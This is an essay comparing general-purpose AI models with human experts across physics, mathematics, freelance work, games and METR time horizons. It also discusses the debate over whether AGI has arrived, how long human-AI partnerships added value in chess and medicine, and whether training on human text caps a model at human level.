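| City driving | 2017 or earlier: between the worst and best drivers | By 2023: far safer than the average driver | 6 or more |

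Speech is missing because the studies give no date at which programs matched a human beginner. The driving row is also incomplete because it ends at the average driver rather than the best.

Machines took between 18 and 49 years to cross the human range in the games, much longer than even the slower estimate for ImageNet. But a chess program had to beat people who had played since childhood, while an ImageNet program only had to beat the 5.1% error rate of someone who had practised on 500 pictures. AI Impacts points out that sorting pictures into these categories isn't a popular activity, so nobody knows how well a talented person could do after years of it. If people had competed at it professionally, machines would probably have taken longer to cross the human range.

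ImageNet fits the pattern Yudkowsky expected better than chess does. Programs spent over 14 years below the level of untrained people and then passed a trained person within three years. In detecting retinopathy, by contrast, programs were close to the experts from the start but took twenty years to match them, more than twice as long as chess programs took to get from grandmaster level to the human record.

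## How general-purpose AI models compare with people now

A single general-purpose model can attempt a physics calculation, a freelance job and an unfamiliar game, unlike a program built only to grade photographs of the eye or drive a taxi. The model's results depend partly on its *harness*, the software that gives it tools, a memory and a way to act. A model that works through a task in a harness with little human help is called an *agent*.

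### Calculations with answers and problems without them

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) asked theoretical physicists for the hardest unpublished problems they could supply, each with a checkable answer that nobody could guess, and collected 50. Contributors often took a calculation from one of their own recent papers and changed its conditions, so that the method still worked but the answer was new. One problem moves a published result about gravity from five dimensions to four. One of the original paper's authors needed about a day to solve it, and other experts would have needed several.

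GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, answered 49 of the 50 problems correctly with web search, at about $2.30 a problem, and 46 without it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 got 46 with or without search, and the weakest of the five agents got 21 with search. Only the final answer counted, so a correct answer with a bad argument would have passed. Each agent took the test only once.

No physicist took the test, so the comparison with people rests on an estimate that a world expert could solve a typical problem in about a day or less. Chandra and colleagues doubt that any physicist could attempt more than a fraction of the problems, and they conclude that some models may already surpass the best researchers at concrete calculations. A specialist might still equal Astra on the few problems in her own field, even if she scored far below it overall.

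They first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong, then found errors in the experts' solutions. Rechecking only the answers marked wrong can raise a score but can't lower it, as with the ImageNet reviews. The bias should be small here, though, because an agent and an expert would rarely reach the same wrong answer if it can't be guessed.

Solving an open problem means doing something no one has done before. OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 mathematics problems, mostly with a single prompt each, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts that solved or advanced 372 problems. It withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, Retraction Watch reported. About 45% of the manuscripts have proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in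 Lean* (2026).

A score of 372 out of 4,000 is about 9%, but people score zero by definition on a list of unsolved problems. That comparison overstates the model's ability if few people had tried some of the problems, and "solved or advanced" counts partial answers along with complete ones. Neither doubt applies to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow and are the subject of one of mathematics' million-dollar prize problems. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) report in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* that about ten thousand agents running an internal OpenAI model took 88 hours to prove that the equations can break down when a smooth outside force drives the fluid.

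### From a calculation to a research project

Astra does much worse when it has to carry out a whole research project. *FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke and colleagues, 2026) has 56 tasks based on projects that 42 physicists had carried out themselves. The agent gets the kind of brief a supervisor might give at the start of a project, with no method, and has ten hours to produce numerical results and a paper. It passes only if the numbers are right and the paper meets every requirement the physicist considers essential, as judged by another AI model. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest pass rate, at 27.4% (46 of 168 attempts), and Astra's was 23.2%.

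The original projects took more than 8,000 hours in total, or roughly 143 hours each, so these tasks are longer than the calculations as well as more open-ended. Length alone could explain a large drop. If a project consisted of 72 independent calculations and an agent got each right 98% of the time, it would get them all right only 23% of the time (0.98^72).

The physicists read Astra's attempts and blamed a lack of rigour in 48% of the failed ones, poor physical intuition in 34% and poor use of the literature in 27%, with some attempts failing for several reasons. They found few failures due to bad calculations or gaps in knowledge. In a typical lapse, the agent checked its result using a method that relied on the same wrong assumption.

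No physicist repeated a project in ten hours, so we can't read 27.4% as a fraction of human ability. The closest human baseline is the physicists' own papers, which scored 96% on the requirements that apply to a manuscript, but the physicists had written those requirements and spent months on the work. Unfair marking explains only a little of the gap. You and colleagues found that nine of Astra's 168 attempts had been wrongly marked as failures, and they fixed the faulty tasks before reporting the final scores.

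Agents look more impressive when they can choose what to pursue. Gusev and Bernal Neira gave groups of agents a topic or a whole field, access to the literature and an instruction to keep making progress, but no scientific ideas. Within weeks the agents had written more than the two researchers could review in months, and the researchers found no major scientific error in the part they checked. These agents could abandon whatever wasn't working, whereas *FrontierPhysics* requires agents to reach a result that somebody else has chosen. OpenAI's 372 results also came from a much longer list of problems. A method that succeeds 9% of the time is valuable if you have 4,000 problems and can recognise a success, but it will probably fail on any particular problem.

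Choosing which problems to work on is also a skill. Chandra and colleagues report that agents asked to propose new problems focus on details that people would find uninteresting, and that when agents get stuck, they are bad at switching to an easier but equally interesting problem. This report is based on the researchers' own experience, without measurements.

Any of these weaknesses may be temporary. Gusev and Bernal Neira warn that a failure is evidence about only one model on one date. In tests by You and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, passed 7.1% of attempts at the same research projects, compared with Astra's 23.2%.

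### Freelance jobs and unfamiliar games

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to do. An agent succeeds if judges consider its work at least as good as the professional's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects at launch. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic reported success rates of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and Astra.

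The right standard for human level on this test is a score of 50% or slightly more, rather than 100%. If two equally good professionals did the same projects, each would do at least as well as the other about that often, because a tie counts as a success for both. Fable 5.2 is therefore fairly close to the professionals on average. But that average could combine some projects that the agent does better than any freelancer with others that it can't do at all.

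ARC-AGI-3 tests how well an agent learns something new. The agent plays unfamiliar games without instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal. Every leading model scored below 1% when the test came out, according to R&D World. GPT-5.6 Sol later reached 7.8%. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, reports two scores for Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%.

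The difference comes from memory. In the standard harness, which produced the 62.7%, Astra carries forward only the notes it writes. A harness suited to OpenAI's models also preserves Astra's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories. There, Astra scored 96.7% even at its lowest reasoning setting, far above its best score without that memory. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol had used the standard harness. The fair comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%.

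The higher score is arguably the fairer one to compare with people's, since people remember their reasoning between moves. But ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games using only its own notes. With the better memory, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

That baseline is a median of people who succeeded. In one game listed in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, only two of ten people finished all six levels, and three finished only one. So Astra has probably passed the average person at these games, but we can't tell from a median whether it has passed the best person. The games also have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most work.

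### Measuring a model by the length of a job

The research organisation METR has a measure that avoids having to pick a single human level. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's *50% time horizon* as the length of task at which it should succeed half the time, where length means how long a human expert takes. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and computer security to complete most of its tasks as quickly as they can. It averages the times of those who succeed, then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. We can write the curve as

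p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b)

where p is the model's chance of success, t is the human time, h is the time horizon and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is 0.5. Suppose h is 16 hours and b is 1. The model then succeeds at 80% of four-hour tasks and 20% of 64-hour tasks. Its own working time doesn't enter the formula, and agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

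| Model | Year | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | 50 minutes |
| o3 | 2025 | Nearly 2 hours |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | About 2 hours 17 minutes |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | About a working week |

The first three figures come from a review on emptysqua.re of METR's original paper. By May 2026 METR was warning that its tasks were too short to measure horizons above 16 hours reliably. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November, is an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information for both the working-week figure and the horizon doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

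The table roughly matches that pace. If a working week is 40 hours, the horizon grew 48-fold in the 18 months between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Astra, doubling every 3.3 months. In the years up to early 2025, it doubled about every seven months. METR changed its tasks in between, so the figures aren't strictly comparable.

The length of tasks a model can complete, called its time horizon, is more informative than a single human-level threshold because a model can be reliable on half-hour tasks and hopeless on month-long ones. It also has no upper limit, unlike a test score. But it doesn't place the model within the human range, because METR times only the people who succeed and doesn't calculate a horizon for people, who would also have one because they fail at long tasks too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for failed human attempts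 raises the models' horizons by 28% to 47%.

The same analysis found that the doubling time barely changes under different assumptions, but that the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 40-hour horizon could therefore be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

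METR's figures also overstate how much ordinary work a model can do. Most of the tasks behind them are self-contained and can be marked automatically, and the people METR times are like new hires who don't know the project. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared METR-style estimates with horizons that OpenAI and Google measured on their own internal work. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. The estimates were extrapolated from a different index, so the conversion may account for some of the gap.

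Models did badly at the tasks in the November update that depend on judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers, who thought none of them were useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### The dispute over whether AGI has arrived

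When OpenAI released Astra, its president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, said that AGI "has arrived". The AI critic Gary Marcus responded to Huang by citing ten very different tasks that he and Miles Brundage had proposed. Under their proposal, a system must complete at least eight to provide strong evidence of generality. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) compared Astra against these tasks and many older tests. It noted that neither executive had defined AGI and that no test of AGI is generally accepted.

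Much of the disagreement is about how to combine uneven skills into one verdict. Our tax program scores 400, 200, 120 and 60 on four skills where the human adviser scores 100, and each of its scores doubles every two years. Three reasonable rules for combining these scores give different dates for when the program reaches human level.

| Rule | When the program reaches human level |
|---|---|
| Its average score is at least 100 | 1.9 years ago |
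| Most of its skills (three of four) are at least 100 | 6 months ago |
| Every skill is at least 100 | In 1.5 years |

So people who agree about every score can disagree by more than three years about when the program became human-level. The average also depends on each scale's units, as Kelly's objection would suggest, and one very high score can hide several weak ones.

Definitions of AGI use all three rules. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework that combines ten mental abilities into an overall score. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, with GPT-5 strong in mathematics and general knowledge but poor at storing long-term memories. In the definitions that Fletcher and Khan collected, OpenAI and Google require AI to outperform or match people at "most" of the relevant work or tasks, while Microsoft requires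 it to match people at all tasks. ARC Prize requires a system that can learn any skill a person can, just as efficiently, and says that Astra's result doesn't prove Astra is AGI. Marcus and Brundage's rule is slightly more lenient than requiring everything, since a system may fail two of their ten tasks, but not three, however well it does on the rest.

Brockman and Huang's position is easiest to defend by averaging scores across tasks, or by being generous about which tasks count towards "most". OpenAI reported scores for Astra ranging from 41.4% on a test called AutomationBench to 97.6% on a set of very hard mathematics problems, and a reader could reasonably call that overall level general intelligence. OpenAI's own definition is harder to meet because it requires systems to outperform people at most economically valuable work. Astra's freelance projects were at least as good as the professionals'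 only about a fifth of the time. Freelance projects are a small part of the economy, but they are a closer test of paid work than puzzles are.

Others in the dispute distinguish how general a model is from how capable it is. In Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google argues that the first large language models were already general, though not very capable. By that standard, AGI arrived years ago and didn't have to match people at any particular task. The AI researcher Joscha Bach objects to how current models get their abilities, because he thinks a truly intelligent system wouldn't need to read the whole internet. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test this objection, because it counts the actions Astra needs to learn a new game but leaves out everything Astra had learned before.

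Ben Goertzel, an early promoter of the idea of AGI, told Musser that Astra only does faster what he could do himself, and that it lacks a creative spark. His experience is compatible with Astra's physics results, because people mostly give an assistant work from their own field, where they are strongest. Goertzel would presumably do much worse on fifty problems from across theoretical physics. He also calls the human level "an arbitrary point", so he doesn't expect AI to stop there.

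The program's average score across skills roughly indicates how much of the tax office's work it could take over if people did the rest, but its weakest skill determines whether the office can let it work unsupervised.

### Different stages in different skills

These results don't show general-purpose AI settling at human level. Astra matches or passes specialists at physics calculations, probably beats the average person at learning new games, and is well below professionals at freelance projects. Its failures at whole research projects come mainly from weak reasoning and intuition, and seldom from missing knowledge. In mathematics, where results can go beyond anything people have achieved, AI has passed the best human results on some problems, with no sign of a pause at that level.

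Progress on freelance work suggests roughly how briefly AI might stay near human level in a single skill. The best agents' success rate rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months. Under the Elo formula, those rates correspond to deficits of 636 and 61 points, a gain of about 575 points. If we again call players near-equals when they are within 100 points of each other, agents improving at this pace would cross that band in about four and a half months. Chess programs took nearly five years to cross it.

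This calculation counts ties as wins, treats all projects alike and draws a trend through only two points. The projects that agents still fail are probably harder than the ones they have mastered, so progress could slow before they reach the top of the band. We can't make even this rough an estimate for judgement, because METR's researchers found none of the AI-designed tests useful, and we can't tell from a score of zero whether the models narrowly missed the standard or fell far short of it.

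## How long people add value to a machine that has caught up with them

A machine that outperforms every person may still do better work with a person's help. If people can keep helping for decades after AI passes them, much of what the matching view predicts about working life would still come true. Chess has the longest record of such partnerships, because players began teaming up with programs soon after the programs could beat them.

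### From advanced chess to freestyle

In 1998, a year after losing to Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in a match where each man had a PC running a chess program. Kasparov called the format *advanced chess*. Players later borrowed the word *centaur* for a team of a person and a machine. In *The Chess Master and the Computer* (Kasparov, 2010), he recalls that with the program's help he could worry less about tactical blunders and think about strategy. A month earlier he had beaten Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess, but with computers on both sides they drew 3–3. Kasparov concluded that the machine had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics, though ten games are too few to establish that. Because both men had a program, the match also didn't test whether a person using a program played better than the program alone.

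The *freestyle* tournaments came closer to testing this. Anyone could enter, with any mix of people and computers. The first was held on Playchess.com in 2005. *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (ChessBase, 2005) reports that two machines running Hydra, a program with special hardware, went out before the quarter-finals. Two American amateurs using three computers won. *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (ChessBase, 2005) gives their ratings as 1685 and 1398. Under the Elo formula, a player rated 1685 should score about one point in a hundred games against a grandmaster rated 2500, yet these two beat teams of strong grandmasters.

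Kasparov credited the amateurs' skill at directing their computers to look deeply into the right positions. He concluded that a weak player with a machine and a good process could beat both a strong computer alone and a strong player with a machine and a worse process. People have often repeated this conclusion, usually without mentioning what happened next. In April 2006 a team called Zor-Champ won the second tournament, and ChessBase's *Zor-Champ wins Freestyle Tournament* (2006) describes the team as "driven by the program Hydra". Hydra had failed early in the previous tournament, so neither result is much evidence by itself.

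### Regan's comparison of teams with engines

There were eight of these tournaments between 2005 and 2008, enough to compare the quality of the moves instead of the results. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* (2013), by the computer scientist Kenneth Regan, compares 850 freestyle performances, each with at least 100 moves, with 849 performances by engines playing alone in the same years. Half of the engine performances came from international computer championships and half from long test matches run by a group called CEGT.

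Regan then evaluated every move with Stockfish 4, an engine released five years after the last tournament. An older version of his study had used Rybka 3, which might have biased the results towards the many teams that had played with earlier versions of Rybka.

| Measure | What it captures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Move matching | How often the player chose Stockfish's preferred move | Teams took 8 of the top 10 places, 42 of the top 50 and 85 of the top 100 |
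| Average error | How much value the player lost per move, by Stockfish's reckoning | Teams did not quite break even |
| Scaled error | The same, with errors counting for less when one side is already ahead | Teams did not quite break even |

Two groups of equal size and quality would each take about 50 of the top 100 places on each measure. The teams were far ahead on move matching and slightly behind on error. Both can happen because a team can match Stockfish's moves more often than an engine does and still lose more per move on average. Suppose, with invented numbers, that out of 100 moves a team matches Stockfish on 60 and loses 0.1 pawns on each of the other 40, while an engine matches on 55 and loses 0.08 pawns on each of the other 45. The team's average error is then 0.04 pawns and the engine's is 0.036.

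Average error probably measures strength better than the matching score, because a move can differ from Stockfish's choice and be just as good. A team that consults several engines may also favor moves that engines agree on, which would raise its matching score without improving its play. But the CEGT engines, which did best on the error measures, had two hours for their first 40 moves, while the teams had 60 to 90 minutes for the whole game, plus a few seconds per move. With equal time, the teams might have done better than the engines.

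Regan's data therefore don't clearly show that people improved on engines, even in the years remembered as the high point of centaur chess. A stricter test would have compared each team with its own engine playing alone on the same hardware.

### The phase in which nobody can help

The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter about AI, quotes Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, who proposed names for the stages a machine goes through in any field. The machine is *subhuman* until it can do the task about as well as ordinary people. In the *human* phase it becomes better than many or most of them, and in the *superhuman* phase it is better than the best person. In that phase, the best person using the machine may still do better than the machine alone. The *ultrahuman* phase begins when no person can improve the machine's results.

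We can define the *partnership period* as the time during which a team of a person and a machine outperforms both the best person and the machine alone. A team that always accepts the machine's proposals performs exactly as well as the machine. The period ends when overruling the machine does more harm than good on average.

Estimates of when that happened in chess differ by a decade.

| Source | Evidence | When people stopped helping | Years after 1998 |
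|---|---|---|---|
| Gwern, reported by The Algorithmic Bridge | By the end of 2015 the best teams mostly drew with the best engines | 2011–2020 | 13–22 |
| Anicker | Interviews, forums and commentary by professional players | By 2017 | 19 or fewer |
| The Algorithmic Bridge | Teams and engines draw with each other | 2020 | 22 |
| Edwards | His own correspondence games | Nearly over from about 2021 | About 23 |

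One tournament result supports the middle of this range. In 2017 an engine finished first in a freestyle event called the Ultimate Challenge, and the best centaur came third.

In *When machines take over*, the sociologist Fabian Anicker (2025) explains why the partnership worked at first. Programmers built the early engines on rules that grandmasters could put into words. These engines examined more than ten million positions a move, compared with about a hundred for a grandmaster, but they were weak in quiet positions that required long-term planning. Grandmasters could recognise good plans in those positions without being able to say how, so the two complemented each other. Later engines learned by playing themselves and no longer depended on what people could explain. Anicker writes that by 2017, even before these engines arrived, human intervention could only make computers play worse.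 He bases this judgement on how chess people talk about engines, and didn't test it by having human-computer teams play against engines.

In a 2018 comment that avturchin (2018) reposted in *Gwern about centaurs*, Gwern also gave a shorter figure, writing that the centaur era in chess "lasted barely a decade". That fits if we count from the first freestyle tournament rather than León. He thought the era would have been even shorter if serious research on computer chess had continued after Deep Blue. In Go he put it at a year at best, from AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol, when a champion might have caught some of its errors, to its match with Ke Jie. A reader objected that games with fixed options and full information are a poor guide to the rest of human work. Gwern replied that Kasparov and the economist Tyler Cowen had been happy to generalise from chess while it favoured partnership. This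 is a fair complaint about them, but it doesn't answer the objection.

### What correspondence players still do

Correspondence chess gives people the best chance of adding something to an engine's play, because players take days over a move and may use any engine they like. Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd world championship, describes several attempts to do this in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (Edwards, 2023). In one game, the engines of the time recommended a line that won a pawn but led to an endgame the defender could hold by blocking the dark squares. Edwards chose a different endgame that was winning, though the win was too many moves ahead for the engines to find.

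He had less success in the championship final, after engines had improved. He planned to manoeuvre behind a fixed line of pawns until his opponent made a fatal pawn advance. He spent 37 moves getting the first part of that advance. The next part would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, and the rules allow a draw after 50, so he tried another approach and drew. Edwards thinks such slow manoeuvring may now be the main hope left to people.

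Most games now end in draws. In Edwards's championship, 119 of the 136 games were drawn, according to the technology site Slashdot. For the next final, which ended in August 2025, *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2025) lists 126 draws and ten wins, all ten resulting from one player's death. Ten players shared the title. A year later, 54% of the games in the 34th final had finished, all of them drawn, according to Tani's 2026 report of the same name.

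These results don't show whether the human players still contribute anything. Both sides have a person and an engine, so any human contribution could cancel out. And if good play by both sides leads to a draw, as it seems to, even a real improvement would rarely change a result. Showing that people add nothing would require entering an unassisted engine on equal hardware and finding that its opponents didn't beat it more often than it beat them. One hint that hardware now matters more than people is that Edwards blames the Russian team's poor result in a correspondence olympiad mainly on sanctions, which cut its players off from powerful computers.

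Entries for the championship's preliminary stage rose by 23% in 2026. People evidently enjoy working with engines whether or not they improve the engines' play.

Cowen, once a prominent believer in the partnership, gave another reason to think it is over. In Marginal Revolution's *"Centaur chess" is now run by computers*, he points out that the person's job was often to decide which program to trust when several disagreed. That job vanished as engines became overwhelmingly strong. It returned when there were again strong engines built on different principles, but by then a program could do it. Researchers combined up to ten versions of AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught chess program, each trained for a different strategy, and the combination played better than AlphaZero alone. They didn't test a person choosing among the versions, so a skilled person might still have chosen better, but the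 result shows that machines can also do the work of managing machines.

### Experiments outside games

Studies of people working with AI often show that the AI helped the people. To know whether the people helped the AI, researchers also need to measure the AI working alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a review in Nature Human Behaviour, included only experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It covered 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, with 370 comparisons among them.

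*Hedges' g* puts results from different scales into common units by dividing the difference between two averages by the typical spread of individual scores, with a correction for small samples. By this measure, people working with AI scored 0.64 higher than people alone. If scores follow a bell curve, the average assisted person would beat about 74% of unassisted people. But people working with AI scored 0.23 lower than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI.

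The average combines two opposite results. When people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed both by 0.46, but when the AI was better, adding a person lowered the result by 0.54. Combinations did worse than the better partner on decisions, where people chose from a fixed set of options, and somewhat better on creative tasks such as writing, though chance could explain that gain.

One set of experiments shows the split clearly because the AI was right 73% of the time in both tasks and the participants came from the same pool.

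| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. In more than 95% of the systems they reviewed, a person made the final decision.

If they are right, the partnership period in many fields could be close to zero, since people would stop helping at about the time the AI passed them. Chess teams did better, but their members had often practised with engines and could investigate a doubtful move by running more analysis. Most experimental participants had no such practice. The comparison also sets the standard slightly too high, because picking the better of two measured scores favours whichever was lucky. And it covers different tasks at one time, whereas the partnership period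 concerns one task as the AI improves.

A newer review, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), covers generative AI, the kind that writes text and makes images. It found much the same pattern in 420 papers, few of which were in the earlier review. People working with AI scored 0.53 higher than people alone, but 0.35 lower than whichever of the two did better alone. Leaving out unusual experiments shrinks that shortfall to 0.20. The estimates are too uncertain to show whether people have become more of a hindrance since the first review.

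Only 171 of its 1,955 comparisons include AI alone, so more than nine in ten can't show whether the person added anything. It also requires peer review, which delays results, so many of the AI systems are probably well behind current ones. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, which favours partnership, but this was a pattern across studies and may have had other causes.

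The review itself shows how the division of work between people and AI is changing. AI agents searched for papers, read them and extracted the numbers, while the human authors checked samples of 30 papers at each stage. An agent built on a rival company's model checked another 30 and found no wrong averages, spreads or sample sizes. Even if that agent missed nothing, a sample of 30 is small enough that the data extracted from nearly 10% of papers could still contain errors.

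### Radiologists with and without AI

The largest recent trial in medicine has the same gap. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports on about 106,000 Swedish women randomly assigned to have their breast screening images read either by radiologists with AI support or by two radiologists without it. Radiologists with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for the pairs without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were also 12% rarer with AI, though chance could explain that difference.

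The trial is strong evidence that AI helps radiologists, but it can't show whether radiologists help the AI, because it had no arm in which AI read the images alone. ecancer reported that interim results had already shown a 44% fall in the radiologists' reading work, which means that AI could replace much of the second reader's work without making screening worse. This doesn't settle whether AI could also replace the first reader. Vaccaro and colleagues note that comparing a human-AI team with people alone makes sense where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation. Radiologists may therefore remain part of screening for some time, whether or not they improve the result.

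### How good a checker has to be

Suppose the tax adviser reviews the program's answers and changes those she thinks are wrong. Let a be the share of answers the program gets right, r the share of its errors that she corrects, and s the share of its right answers that she spoils. She improves the result only if

(1 − a) × r > a × s

because the left side is what she gains and the right side is what she loses. If she corrects half of the program's errors, the number of right answers she can afford to spoil falls quickly as the program improves.

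| Program's accuracy | She must spoil fewer than |
|---|---|
| 73% | 1 right answer in 5 |
| 90% | 1 in 18 |
| 99% | 1 in 198 |
| 99.9% | 1 in 1,998 |

In practice r will probably fall too, because the remaining errors tend to be the hard ones. Her checking can become harmful even if she gets no worse at it.

A tax adviser who corrects a program only by redoing its reasoning will eventually do more harm than good. But if she knows that a client is getting divorced, and this is information the program can't get, she can correct the resulting error at almost no risk, however good the program is at tax law. People should therefore stay useful longest where they have information the machine lacks. They never had this advantage in chess, because the person and the machine both see the whole board.

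This also means that one job can contain several partnership periods. Our adviser should soon stop checking the program's knowledge of the tax code, where it is already four times as good as she is, but keep noticing what clients leave out. Dividing the work this way avoids the losses seen in the experiments, but it works only while she is still better at something.

### Amodei's forecast for software

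Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared programming to chess in February 2026, on the New York Times podcast episode *Anthropic's Chief on A.I.* Slashdot's *Anthropic's CEO Says AI and Software Engineers Are in 'Centaur Phase'* summarises his argument. He said that fifteen or twenty years earlier, a person checking a chess engine's moves could beat any person or engine alone, but that engines then overtook these teams. He thought software engineers were now in the same team phase, and that it might be "very brief". His dates for chess fit the freestyle tournaments, although Regan's error measures make the teams' advantage less certain than he implied. His company sells AI for programming, so he has a commercial interest in the forecast.

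Ten months later the phase doesn't appear to be over. In *AppSci-Bench*, the closest thing to a direct test, the better of two people working with an AI model beat an agent running on the same model on most tasks. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the better of two attempts would beat a third about two times in three even if all three were equally good on average. The models' failure to design useful tests for METR is clearer evidence that people still matter. Engineers with better judgement about what is worth building could presumably still improve an agent's work.

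METR's time horizons are growing rapidly, which suggests that people could soon stop adding value to machines that have caught up with them. But a time horizon measures how much an agent can do alone, and a person might still improve the result.

The chess record allows a very rough estimate of how long a "very brief" period might last. From the end of 1998, the top engine gained 778 rating points by the end of 2008, when people may still have been helping, and had gained 1,113 by the end of 2020, when they probably no longer were. AI agents doing freelance projects have recently improved by the equivalent of about 44 points a month. At that rate, gains of the same size would take between a year and a half and a little over two years. The estimate assumes that people stop being useful after a similar gain in every field, which nobody has shown. It also uses the rate of improvement in freelance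 work, which covers much more than software.

Human-machine partnerships could last longer in software than in chess because engineers can take on larger tasks. The rules of chess never changed, so once engines could handle the whole game, a human partner had nothing left to do. When agents take over week-long programming tasks, engineers can move on to directing year-long projects. Each partnership might be brief, but engineers could stay employed through a series of them for as long as they can find larger tasks that agents still do badly.

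## Whether learning from people holds AI at human level

Engineers can keep moving to larger tasks only while agents keep taking over the smaller ones. That might stop, because agents first learned to program from code that people wrote, and there seems to be no reason a system that imitates people would become better than them.

*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) sets out, and then tests, a reason to expect that a language model will at best match the experts who wrote its training text. The reason is that basic training rewards the model only for predicting the next piece of text, not for being right about tax or chess.

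For each prediction, the model's penalty is −ln q, where q is the probability it gave to what the person wrote. Suppose 70% of advisers' letters answer some tax question correctly, and each of three wrong answers appears in 10%. A model that predicts exactly those shares has an average penalty of 0.94. A model that puts 97% on the right answer and 1% on each wrong one has an average penalty of 1.40, because its penalty is 4.6 whenever an adviser is wrong. Training therefore pushes the model to reproduce the advisers' errors as often as they make them.

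But the same objective rewards abilities that the writers lacked. A textbook writer can multiply 89 by 97 and print "8,633 = 89 × 97". A model reads 8,633 first, and to predict the rest it has to find the factors, which is harder than multiplying. A medical record may list a patient's symptoms before the surgeon's findings, so the model has to predict the findings from the symptoms, while the writer already knew them. A perfect predictor of human text would be far better than people at many things, though training may not produce anything close to one.

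### How a model can outplay its teachers

Zhang and colleagues tested the argument with chess games from the website Lichess. They trained small models only on games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 or 1500. The models received each game as a string of moves, without a board or the rules.

Such a model gives every possible continuation a probability, and a setting called *temperature* controls how the program chooses among them. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to one. At a temperature of 1, it chooses in proportion to the original probabilities. In the tax example, lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the chance of the right answer from 70% to 94%, and near zero the program almost always gives it.

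At a temperature near zero, the models trained on chess players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at around 1500. Under the Elo formula, a player rated 1500 should score about 95 points in a hundred games against one rated 1000. Zhang and colleagues also proved that, in an idealised setting, a model at a temperature of 1 can't beat its best teacher, because its results are the average of its teachers' results. So the imitation argument holds for faithful imitation, but developers can run a model at a lower temperature.

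Low temperatures help because they work like a majority vote. Weak players often choose reasonable moves and then blunder, but different players blunder in different positions, so the most common move is usually better than a typical player's. Lowering the temperature raised the model's average chance of winning from 37.8% to 40.0%, as judged by Stockfish, and much of the gain came from a few positions where a mistake would have sharply reduced that chance.

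The vote fails when people make the same mistake. If 60% of tax advisers believe the same myth, a model at low temperature will repeat it every time and do worse than the average adviser. The chess model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues found less variety in those players' moves. They suggest that a player rated 1000 plays like a careless player rated 1500, but a player rated 1500 doesn't play like a careless player rated 2000. The model is also small and isn't shown the board, so it may have reached its own limit at about that level.

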